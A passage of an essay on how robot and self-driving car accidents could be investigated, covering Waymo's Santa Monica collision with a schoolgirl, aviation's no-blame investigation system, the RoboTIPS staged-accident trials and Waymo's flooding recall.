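Suppose the team suspects that the training images included too few people lying down. To apply the counterfactual test, engineers add such images, retrain the network and test it on the picture from the accident. But training usually involves random choices, so two networks trained on the same data can score the same picture differently. The engineers therefore need to train several networks with the extra images and several without. If 9 out of 10 networks trained with the extra images recognise the woman, and only 2 out of 10 trained without them do, the missing images made the failure more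 likely. But one of the networks trained with the extra images still misses her, so under the strict test, the failure could have happened anyway.

An investigator would then have to report a change in probability, but a graph can show only a yes or a no. The experiment may also be feasible only for the developer, who has the training data and the computers. Still, some gaps in training data are predictable. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) note that the data used to train driving models often contain too few emergencies, which makes it hard for the models to learn humanlike ways of avoiding collisions.

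Some robots also behave differently from one run to the next in the same situation, because their software starts from random values, as Alpamayo's does, or because programs running side by side finish in a different order. If a robot hits a test dummy in 30 out of 100 reruns, the team knows how dangerous the robot is in that situation, but not why it hit someone in the actual accident. The 30% figure is probably enough for preventing the next accident, but it may not satisfy a family asking why their mother was hit.

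### What a replay can and cannot test

Engineers can replay logged inputs with one thing changed, such as the detection threshold, to see whether the software would have ordered a stop.

Recorded inputs become less reliable for testing changed software once that software acts differently, because they came from a robot that did not stop. If two cars are travelling side by side at the same speed and one starts braking at 7 metres per second squared, they are 14 centimetres apart after 0.2 seconds. A recording from the car that does not brake is still a fair guide to what the braking car's cameras would capture. After one second the gap is 3.5 metres, and the recorded images come from a place the braking car has not reached.

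From that point, engineers need a simulator that generates new images and determines how everyone else behaves. A pedestrian who notices a car braking might stop, speed up or turn back. In their simulations, Schumann and colleagues made the other vehicle follow its course whatever the simulated driver did. That simplification is reasonable for a very short emergency but not for an encounter lasting several seconds.

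A replay also covers only the period that the recorder stored. If the robot's mistake was approaching too fast, a recording of the last two seconds may show only a correct emergency stop.

### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

Companies also simulate what a human driver would have done in the robot's place. Waymo did this after one of its robotaxis hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026.

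The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A student got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

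The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the school zone or at the moment of impact, and its preliminary account contains no comparison with a human driver. As of September 2026, the agency had not determined the probable cause.

The impact speed comes from Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days after the collision. The company said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If both figures are right, the difference matters because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the post gives no distance, braking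 rate or reaction time, so readers cannot check the comparison.

### How much depends on the reaction time

A short calculation gives an idea of how sensitive such a comparison is. Its inputs are illustrative and are not measurements from Santa Monica. Suppose the girl becomes visible when the car is 5 metres away, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared once the driver or the software has reacted. The impact speed is

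v = √(v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t))

where v₀ is the starting speed, a the braking rate, d the distance and t the delay before braking starts. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops before reaching her.

At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.2-second delay. It then has 3.5 metres left to brake and hits her at about 7 mph. With a 0.5-second delay, it has 1.2 metres left and hits her at about 14 mph. The table also shows a longer delay and two lower starting speeds.

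| Delay before braking | Starting at 17 mph | Starting at 15 mph | Starting at 12 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | Hits at 7 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Stops 1.9 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 10 mph | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 0.7 seconds | Hits at 17 mph, before braking starts | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 8 mph |

The first column comes close to Waymo's two speeds, but this does not confirm the inputs, because other combinations of distance and delay fit too. At 8 metres, for example, delays of about 0.6 and 0.9 seconds would give the same impact speeds. Whatever the distance, if both drivers brake equally hard, the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to a difference in delay of only about 0.3 seconds. If the modelled human reacted that much sooner, the model would give the human the same impact speed as the robotaxi.

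Reaction times of this kind are hard to establish. In a laboratory, timing can start when a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting point. In Santa Monica, a researcher could start timing when any part of the girl appeared beyond the Chevrolet, or when it became clear that she would not stop at the edge of the lane. The paper's approach is to start timing when surprising evidence first appears and to model the response as evidence building up. This is sensible, but the modeller still has to define what a driver would have found surprising.

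The calculation also treats the girl as stationary. She was crossing from the robotaxi's left, and the impact near its right headlight suggests she had almost got past it. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

### Before the child came into view

The lower starting speeds in the table matter more than the fast reactions. With these inputs, a person who takes half a second to react but is driving at 12 mph stops just in time, while a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds at 17 mph hits the girl. Waymo's comparison apparently uses the robotaxi's speed for the human driver.

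Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He compares Waymo's public argument with its NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and points out that such models measure what happens once the danger is visible. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. Koopman relies on NHTSA's first description of the scene, which included several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard. The NTSB's later account describes a queue at a stop sign. That may have looked less chaotic, but children are still likely to get out of cars queued outside a school in the morning.

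*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, separates avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun, and uses a model of a human driver to study only the response. This distinction is sound, and it means that a good result for the response does not prove the collision was unavoidable.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. It covers whether a driver brakes or swerves as well as the timing, and the company says that it can also represent a driver who anticipates risks and so avoids conflicts. That could in principle answer Koopman's objection, but the published evidence does not yet cover a case like this one. Schumann and colleagues tested the model on a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that strays across the road and a car that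 fails to yield at an intersection. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit human behaviour in the first two situations and kept them unchanged for the third, which made the third a fair test of whether the model generalises. None of the three involved a pedestrian. An earlier model that they built on did account for hidden areas, so extending the new one to a child behind a parked car seems possible.

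UN rules on automated lane keeping contain two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver, meant to help distinguish preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful these models are. An investigator who uses one relies on its designers' view of good driving and should say so in the report.

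NHTSA framed its inquiry more broadly than Waymo's comparison, and the inquiry does not depend on finding a broken part. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation on 28 January, the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how the car is meant to behave around schools and whether it keeps to speed limits there.

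The agency then asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before contact in reportable incidents, combined with the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other people. It also asked for an explanation of the car's decisions, any simulations, and the causes and "failure mechanism(s)" that Waymo had identified. The text of Waymo's published reply contains these requests but not the answers.

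Thirty seconds is long enough to include the approach through the 15 mph zone. If the records show that the software detected children and a crossing guard but did not slow the car, investigators can rerun the approach at 12 or 15 mph to see whether the car still hits the girl. If it stops in time, her sudden appearance and the car's speed would both be necessary causes, and investigators would next need to ask Waymo who decided how fast its cars should pass a school at 8:30 a.m.

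## How aviation investigates accidents, and its trial on robots

Waymo published its own analysis of the collision in Santa Monica. After a plane crash, a state investigator with access to all the evidence would normally do this analysis instead of the airline. Winfield, Jirotka, Macrae and others have proposed the same arrangement for robots. The flight recorder is the best-known part of this arrangement, but it would be of little use without the other parts.

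### The recorder

In 1953 and 1954, several Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, was helping to study the crashes and thought a recording of the pilots' last words might have explained them. He proposed a recorder in 1954 and built a prototype that stored about four hours of cockpit speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials saw little use for it, and pilots disliked the idea of being recorded. British officials showed more interest in 1958. After an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in June 1960, killing all 29 people on board, the judge who led the inquiry recommended recorders, and Australia became one of the first countries to make cockpit voice recorders compulsory.

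Others besides Warren invented flight recorders. From 1958 the United States required large airliners to carry a simpler device than his, which scratched altitude, speed, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil. Airliners now carry both a voice recorder and a data recorder, in casings built to survive impact, fire and deep water.

Investigators solved the Comet crashes without flight recorders. Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the cabin split, which pointed to metal fatigue. This method works when a failure leaves broken metal, but a wrong decision by a pilot or a program leaves no such evidence. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared in 2009, investigators had automatic messages from the plane showing that its airspeed readings had disagreed. Twenty-three months later, a search ship recovered the recorders from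 the seabed, and investigators learned that a pilot had kept pulling the nose up.

Aviation also loses records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off after landing, so it recorded over the emergency. The draft standard for robots has the same weakness.

### The investigator and the companies

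According to Winfield and colleagues, the first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Countries first adopted the international rules, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, in 1951. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and its investigating authority must be independent. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Investigators need this separation because a regulator's decisions may contribute to a crash, as the NTSB found with Arizona's oversight in the Tempe case.

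The countries where the plane was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring engineers from the manufacturer or the airline as advisers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes such companies "parties" to its investigation. They explain the design and help to read the data, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB writes the analysis itself. It can also remove a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information before investigators vetted it.

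A manufacturer's engineers usually know the machine better than anyone else, but their employer may lose a great deal if the machine caused the accident. The party system is meant to let investigators use the engineers' knowledge without giving them control of the conclusions. The engineers could still steer investigators towards some explanations and away from others.

Under Annex 13, investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report within 12 months if possible. They can address recommendations to anyone able to act on them, including airlines, manufacturers and regulators. A national authority that receives a recommendation must reply but may decline it, so investigators depend on publicity and persuasion. Publishing the report also lets airlines not involved in the crash learn from it.

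### Why investigators do not assign blame

Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not determine blame or liability, and their work must stay separate from proceedings that do.

One reason is candour. A mechanic who skipped a check is more likely to admit it if he cannot lose his job over what he says in the interview. Winfield and colleagues describe airline safety departments that follow the same principle and normally keep what staff tell them away from line managers and disciplinary procedures. Another reason is that a court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke a duty, while an investigator can pursue a cause that involved no breach, such as a stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse. The investigator can also recommend a change before anyone has proved a fault.

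The separation between safety investigations and legal proceedings has limits. The EU regulation of 2010 lets a national authority release investigation records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. This is less strict than the account by Winfield and colleagues, who describe European law as allowing information from major investigations to be used only for safety. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use many of the facts the agency collects. Prosecutors can also run their own inquiries. Air France and Airbus went on trial in Paris over Flight 447 in October 2022, ten years after the investigators' final report.

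A no-blame investigation therefore provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability. It can make a company explain itself to a body that questions and judges the explanation. But that body cannot fine the company or compensate a family, and the only consequence it can directly cause is damage to the company's reputation.

### Learning from flights that landed safely

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Washington and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

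In 1976 the United States set up a national scheme for reporting such near misses. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes names before passing the reports on, so the FAA does not learn who wrote them. In return for information that nobody else may have, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

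Most investigations do not involve a national agency. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of internal investigations every year, often finishing each within days or weeks. In one of their examples, a badly specified maintenance procedure causes a technical failure and the pilots abandon a take-off. Nobody is hurt, but the airline can still correct the procedure. Internal investigations usually examine only the organisation that runs them, whereas a national agency can also examine regulators and how several companies worked together.

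Airlines also analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, which can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed or admitted. Software searches the data for events such as flying too fast close to the ground during an approach. If many crews come in too fast at the same airport, the cause is more likely to be the approach procedure than the pilots. International rules have required this analysis for large airliners since 2005.

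These systems fail when nobody acts on the data they contain. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, in data the FAA already had, more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other around the same airport.

### How much safer flying became

MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a drop by a factor of about 39.

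Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from investigation, because jet engines also became more reliable over the same decades and airlines introduced better simulators, radar and navigation. Investigation contributed to some of these changes too. After the crash of Flight 514, US regulators required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. An engineer had already developed the device, and the investigation helped make it mandatory.

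Private flying is evidence against giving investigation most of the credit for airline safety. The NTSB also investigates crashes of small private planes in the United States, yet they still have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, a far worse record than the airlines'. Private pilots fly simpler aircraft, often alone, and mostly without recorders or a safety department that reads the data. Good investigation apparently cannot make up for all of this. Collecting reports is not enough to prevent harm either. Staff in the English health service report over two million safety incidents a year, according to Winfield and colleagues, and about 50,000 of these involve moderate or severe harm or death.

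The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that investigation identifies particular dangers, and that flying becomes safer when someone has the power and money to remove them.

### The argument for copying aviation

The proposal for robots starts from the premise that accidents are inevitable, especially with robots that work among people. Winfield and colleagues (2020) expect these robots to have more accidents than factory robots because they work close to untrained people in untidy, constantly changing homes. They can also do psychological harm, for example when a user comes to believe that the robot cares about her. The proposal does not depend on the forecast that these robots will have more accidents than factory robots, because some accidents already happen.

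Winfield and colleagues also argue that nobody is ready to investigate robot accidents. They reviewed the British bodies that a family might call after one. A police crash unit would struggle with a car's driving software. The regulators of care homes and workplaces could receive a report about a care robot but probably lacked the expertise to examine it. For many other accidents, the family could only contact the manufacturer. The gap has since narrowed for self-driving vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving these vehicles without assigning blame, but it does not cover a care robot in a private flat.

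The argument also assumes that aviation's methods work and that people trust them. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues say they looked for an industry that people trust more than robotics, and that aviation's procedures help to generate trust but cannot guarantee it. The safety record gives some support to the assumption that the methods work, though less than the fall in deaths at first suggests. The Tempe investigation is more direct evidence, because investigators used aviation's methods on an automated car and found software decisions that the video clips did not show.

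The last premise is that aviation's methods will transfer to robots. Every robot senses, decides and acts, so a recorder can capture those steps, and much of the investigators' work stays the same. Webb and colleagues do not expect every detail of aviation practice to carry over. They also do not treat a robot's account of itself as neutral, and they think a recorder makes people safer only as part of a human investigation.

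Winfield and colleagues would give the investigation to a team of five. Three would be independent: a lead investigator, an expert on how people interact with robots, and an expert on hardware and software. The other two would be a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The NTSB lets companies contribute facts but keeps them out of the analysis, whereas this team would include two people whose employers might have helped cause the accident. In Rose's case, a manager of the retirement complex would help judge the complex's own instruction to wipe the robot with disinfectant.

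Winfield and colleagues conclude that putting robots among people without investigating accidents is as irresponsible as running an airline industry that way. Winfield wants the law to require a recorder in every robot. In *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, Winfield (2025) welcomes the conference's call for mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for. He and his colleagues also want records of near misses, and hope that manufacturers will share data as airlines do, under the motto "anybody's accident is everybody's accident".

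### Staging an accident with a care robot

Experiments can help show whether aviation's methods of investigation also work for robots. Researchers at Oxford and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory began the RoboTIPS project in 2019, planning to stage three robot accidents and have people investigate them. The table lists the trials they ran.

| Date | Robot | What the team staged | Investigators | Reported result |
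|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Care robot, pilot | Accident and investigation | Two Oxford researchers | Correctly worked out the robot's role |
| July 2022 | Care robot, full trial | Accident and investigation | One expert in accident investigation and one in robot safety | Correctly worked out the robot's role |
| June 2023 | Toy dog | Investigation only | A team of volunteers | Found the cause of the dog's behaviour |
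| February 2024 | Exoskeleton | Accident and investigation | An expert in accident investigation and a colleague | High confidence about one accident, low about another |

The original plan included a driverless car, the kind of robot that official investigators most often deal with, but the series never covered one. After the toy dog, the team announced a trial with bionic prostheses, and the third scenario eventually used an exoskeleton.

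*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan for the care-robot trial. An actor would play an 85-year-old woman. Someone with no background in robotics would play the neighbour, and a real healthcare worker would play the paramedic. Neither the neighbour nor the paramedic would know about the accident in advance, and both would write down what they had seen. Investigators from outside the project would get one day to study the statements and the log.

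The pandemic closed the laboratory before the team could do this. In the meantime, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) tested an online version in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*. Participants imagined coming upon an accident with a robot present, decided what to do, and then gave evidence as witnesses. The researchers wanted to learn how people recall such a scene, and thought taking part remotely would be less distressing than seeing a staged accident. They found the method efficient and useful as preparation for laboratory work.

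*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot that followed. Five male colleagues from the laboratory played the parts, so the character Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid on wheels. The two investigators, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, inspected the robot and the room, read the log and interviewed Ross, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the house manager.

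Winfield reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role and recommended changes to how the home was run. He held back the details because the team wanted to repeat the trial with new volunteers. The team did so in July 2022, with five amateur actors and a Pepper robot that followed a fixed program. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators again deduced the robot's role correctly. It says a full report will appear in a journal, but none seems to have been published.

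The result is hard to assess because the published accounts do not describe the investigators' reasoning or what the log contributed to it. If the investigators only had to decide whether the robot had caused the fall, two teams that guessed would both be right a quarter of the time. The investigators may have worked out much more, including why no alarm went out.

The pilot's investigators also had links to the project. Less than two weeks before the pilot, Grieman wrote in The Next Web (2022) that "we have created" the ethical black box. She and Kunze later appear as co-authors in the project's list of *publications and useful links*. Winfield says that neither knew the circumstances of the staged accident. However, he and his colleagues had already published Rose's story and its causes, so anyone who had read it would have had an advantage if the staged version used the same causes.

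### A toy dog that changed its behaviour

In the second scenario, a young girl's attachment to a robot dog becomes an addiction and a source of stress, partly because a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team did not stage the harm. It ran only the investigation, in Oxford on 21 June 2023. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators heard witnesses, inspected the recorder's data and found out why the dog had misbehaved.

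This trial extends the idea of an accident to psychological harm. A recorder can show, for example, when the dog's behaviour changed and how often the girl played with it, but not how she felt. For that, investigators would depend on her, her parents and perhaps a psychologist. Because nobody staged the accident, the trial could not show whether a recorder running in a child's home would have captured the important moments.

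### The exoskeleton trial

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives by far the fullest account of any of the trials. The exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, is from the company Tribonix and weighs 6.2 kilograms. It responds to electrical signals from the upper-arm muscles and powers the elbows, making it easier for the wearer to lift up to 6 kilograms.

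On 21 February 2024, volunteers in Bristol played two warehouse workers (Paul and Mike), a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and an expert representing the manufacturer of an exoskeleton. In the scenario, Paul wears the exoskeleton and Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul pushed him using the exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face.

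The players had instructions for their own parts but no script, and only Paul's player knew the full scenario. The organisers paused the action at the moment of the accident and helped him to the floor. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation, led the inquiry, and Jack Hughes assisted him. They inspected the scene, interviewed all six players and then read the log.

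The exoskeleton sent twelve values once a second over Bluetooth to a laptop. Four came from the muscle sensors on Paul's upper arms, and two were the decisions that switched the left and right elbow motors on. The other six gave the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. An unplanned fault on the day prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators had two accidents to explain. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log recorded no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in this. They had high confidence in their explanation of Paul's own accident. He had ignored his manager's advice and the company's safety rules, and the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting a box. Every value in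 the log dropped to zero when he fell.

They made four recommendations:

1. Co-workers must keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
2. Workers must obey a senior manager's instruction to stop, or to wait for a supervisor.
3. The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load when it loses power.
4. An alarm should tell the wearer when the muscle sensors have failed.

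The third recommendation addresses Paul's injury most directly. A supervisor might have reached him sooner, but the box would probably still have fallen. The fourth came from the real fault, which exposed a weakness that the organisers had not written into the story.

### How much the log contributed

The investigators had other reasons to be unsure about the scuffle besides the missing muscle data. The log recorded only one reading a second, so a half-second shove had an even chance of falling between two readings. It also covered only the elbows, and a person can push from the shoulders with straight arms. Muscle readings might have shown that Paul tensed his arms, but he could have done that to keep his balance. The scenario includes both men's versions but not which one is true, so the investigators may have had no correct answer to find.

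The organisers knew the robot had lost power because they had disconnected the power themselves. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but a failed data link might also produce zeros, and one part of the recording had already failed that day. An elbow motor cannot cool to zero degrees in a second, so at least the temperature readings must have been missing data. In the discussion afterwards, the participants recognised the problem and recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working.

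A heartbeat signal would distinguish a working exoskeleton with zero readings from one that has stopped. But if it travelled over the same Bluetooth link, it would disappear whether the power or the link failed. The recorder could tell these failures apart if it sat on the exoskeleton, ran on its own battery and logged the supply voltage.

For safety, the organisers cut the power while Paul's player was not moving a box. The torque readings just before they dropped to zero should therefore have shown little load, which conflicts with Paul's story that he was lifting a box. The paper does not mention whether the investigators noticed. They probably relied mostly on Paul for that part of their finding, and his player knew the whole scenario in advance. A real casualty might have remembered less or misremembered what happened.

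The reported confidence levels are also imprecise. What appears to be an earlier draft of the paper by Winfield and colleagues gives "reasonable confidence" for the scuffle, rather than the published version's low confidence, and lists only the first three recommendations. The published version is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

The trial cannot establish Winfield and colleagues' conclusion that the recorder played a critical role, because no team investigated the same accident without the log. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and in the scenario the paramedic could not move his arm because the frame was stiff. Investigators with only these statements might also have suspected a power failure. The researchers accept that such a trial is not strictly repeatable, but say this is true of any experiment with real robots and people. They could still test the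 log's effect without repeating the accident. They could film the interviews once, show them to twenty teams, give the log to ten of those teams, and count how many in each group identified the power loss.

The same design could help settle when investigators should read the log, with half the teams reading it first and half reading it last. Macrae and Hughes thought afterwards that they should have read it before the interviews, because they would have asked more pointed questions. But they also warned that a log is persuasive but incomplete, so investigators who start with it may interpret witnesses' accounts to fit it.

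The trial gives better evidence on practical matters. The log had only twelve columns, but the investigators struggled to interpret the data. Within a day, they wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team and software that could plot the values over time or replay them. That is close to what the draft of IEEE 7001 requires at its highest level for investigators.

The investigation was less independent than the original plan had promised. Winkle and colleagues wrote that no project researcher would be an investigator, but Macrae, who served as one, had co-written that plan and the 2020 proposal. His expertise made the investigation more realistic, and he had not seen the scenario, but someone outside the project would have been a better judge of whether the recorder was useful. The manufacturer's representative, Appolinaire Etoundi, was also a researcher on the team, and Tribonix's founders had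 helped to plan the accident.

The trial's findings had no direct consequences in the real world, an unrealistic feature that the draft of the paper lists but the published version leaves out. The person playing Paul could not lose his job for ignoring the manager, and Tribonix could not lose a lawsuit over an exoskeleton that froze. The trial therefore could not test whether a promise not to assign blame makes people more honest. A future trial could try to test this by paying the manufacturer's representative a bonus if the investigators miss a power fault that the company already knows about.

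## Where the comparison with aviation fails

The two investigators of the exoskeleton accident had one machine to examine, six cooperative witnesses, and software that nobody changed during the investigation. Airline investigators often work under similar conditions. Investigators of robot accidents in homes and on streets usually will not, so aviation's methods may work less well for them.

### Many small accidents

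A national agency can spend a year investigating an airliner crash because such crashes are rare. Robot accidents are more frequent and mostly minor. NHTSA counted 118 US crashes involving automated driving systems in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. No agency could spend a year on each of these 237 crashes. The public can also take weeks to learn of a serious one. Stilgoe's 2018 article *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* recounts how a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and the news became public only in late June, through a Tesla blog post.

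Investigators could examine a random sample instead. Suppose 12 of the 237 crashes had the same cause. If investigators examined 60 crashes chosen at random, they would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. They could then search the whole fleet's logs for similar cases. If only two crashes shared the cause, the chance would fall to 44%, so investigators would still need to examine every crash with a serious injury.

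NHTSA's inquiry into Avride, which operates robotaxis for Uber in Dallas, shows what investigators can learn from a group of small crashes. The agency reviewed video of 16 crashes, which caused at most one minor injury in total. Every car had a human monitor in it. The cars had moved into neighbouring lanes or vehicles, failed to slow down behind other cars and hit stationary objects. None of these crashes would have justified a major investigation on its own, but together they led NHTSA to question whether the system was competent to drive. Airline investigators seldom have so many examples of one system's mistakes.

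This approach needs a reasonably complete list of accidents. Such a list exists for US road vehicles because companies must report crashes, but nobody keeps one for home robots.

### Untrained witnesses

Pilots know how their aircraft should behave and practise for emergencies, whereas the witness to a robot accident may be a nine-year-old (as in Santa Monica), a person with dementia, or a passer-by who looked up after hearing a bang.

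Untrained people can still notice a lot. On 20 May 2026 Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer, rode through a storm in Atlanta in a Waymo robotaxi. She told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that it got stuck three times: in a flooded church car park, on a flooded road near Morehouse College, and under a bridge. At the bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through more easily, but the robotaxi took the right lane, where the water was deeper. An investigator could check her account against the car's video.

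Knudsen also said that a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car. In February, Waymo had told Senator Markey about only one exception to remote advice, a tool for moving a stuck car forward. Waymo's practice may have changed by May, its description may have been incomplete, or the car may have reversed itself at the agent's suggestion. A passenger cannot tell which of these happened, but Waymo should be able to from its log of the exchange.

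Pilots file near-miss reports about their own mistakes, and these reports are hard to replace for autonomous robots. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to file one. Its software can report a hazard that it detected but handled badly, if someone at the company has decided to look for such cases, but it cannot report a hazard that it failed to detect.

### Causes inside a learned controller

The Tesla in the 2016 crash hit a truck crossing its path. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* quotes an NTSB staff member who explained in 2017 that the data showed the car had not detected the truck but did not show why. Better recording might have helped, though perhaps not enough. Stilgoe argues that learning systems lose the ability to account for their actions as they become able to act on unfamiliar information, and he compares their decisions to hunches.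 When Google's software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas, the company's own engineers could not pinpoint the problem.

However, airline investigators have always had to explain the behaviour of pilots, which, like a neural network's, comes from training. They could not look inside the mind of the pilot who kept pulling the nose up on Flight 447, so they reconstructed what he could see and hear, and studied his training and how other crews had reacted to similar failures. A neural network is easier to test in some ways, because engineers can run the same copy thousands of times and change one input at a time. But investigators have a lifetime's experience of how tired or frightened people make mistakes, and no comparable experience of neural networks.

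Many causes also lie outside the network. In 2022 Carl Macrae reanalysed the public reports on the Tempe crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* and sorted the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Epistemic risks arise from what people know, or wrongly think they know, about a system. Uber's belief that one operator would keep watching the road could be an example. Investigators can find such causes in documents and interviews, as they do after plane crashes, even if nobody can explain the network's output.

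Investigators of robot accidents need more access to the company than air crash investigators need to an airline. After a plane crash, investigators can usually examine another aircraft of the same type. Nobody can buy a copy of Waymo's driving software, so outsiders can rerun it only if Waymo lets them or a law forces it to. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, recommends that developers keep activity logs and give investigators documentation and access to the system on request, because public incident reports leave out much of what explains a failure. The paper concerns software agents, but its recommendations also suit robots.

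### The flooded roads

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and any major change to it, and many nearly identical planes then fly for decades. Lessons from one crash therefore usually apply to the rest of the fleet. Robotaxi companies change their software much more often, so a finding can be out of date before investigators publish it. Waymo's problems with flooding in 2026 show both the benefit and the danger of such frequent changes.

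On 20 April an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Floodwater swept it into Salado Creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews recovered it four days later, and that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. The chronology in the recall report starts on 20 April, so it omits the earlier incident. Waymo may have considered that incident a separate problem, since the recall covers only higher-speed roads.

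The car detected the water, so the failure was at least partly in how the software responded. The report describes the defect but not its cause. Perhaps the designers worried that a car stopping on a fast road would be hit from behind.

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It later recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. No airline could modify thousands of aircraft in a day. But these limits only changed where and when the cars drove, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company's report did not describe that remedy and had to be amended.

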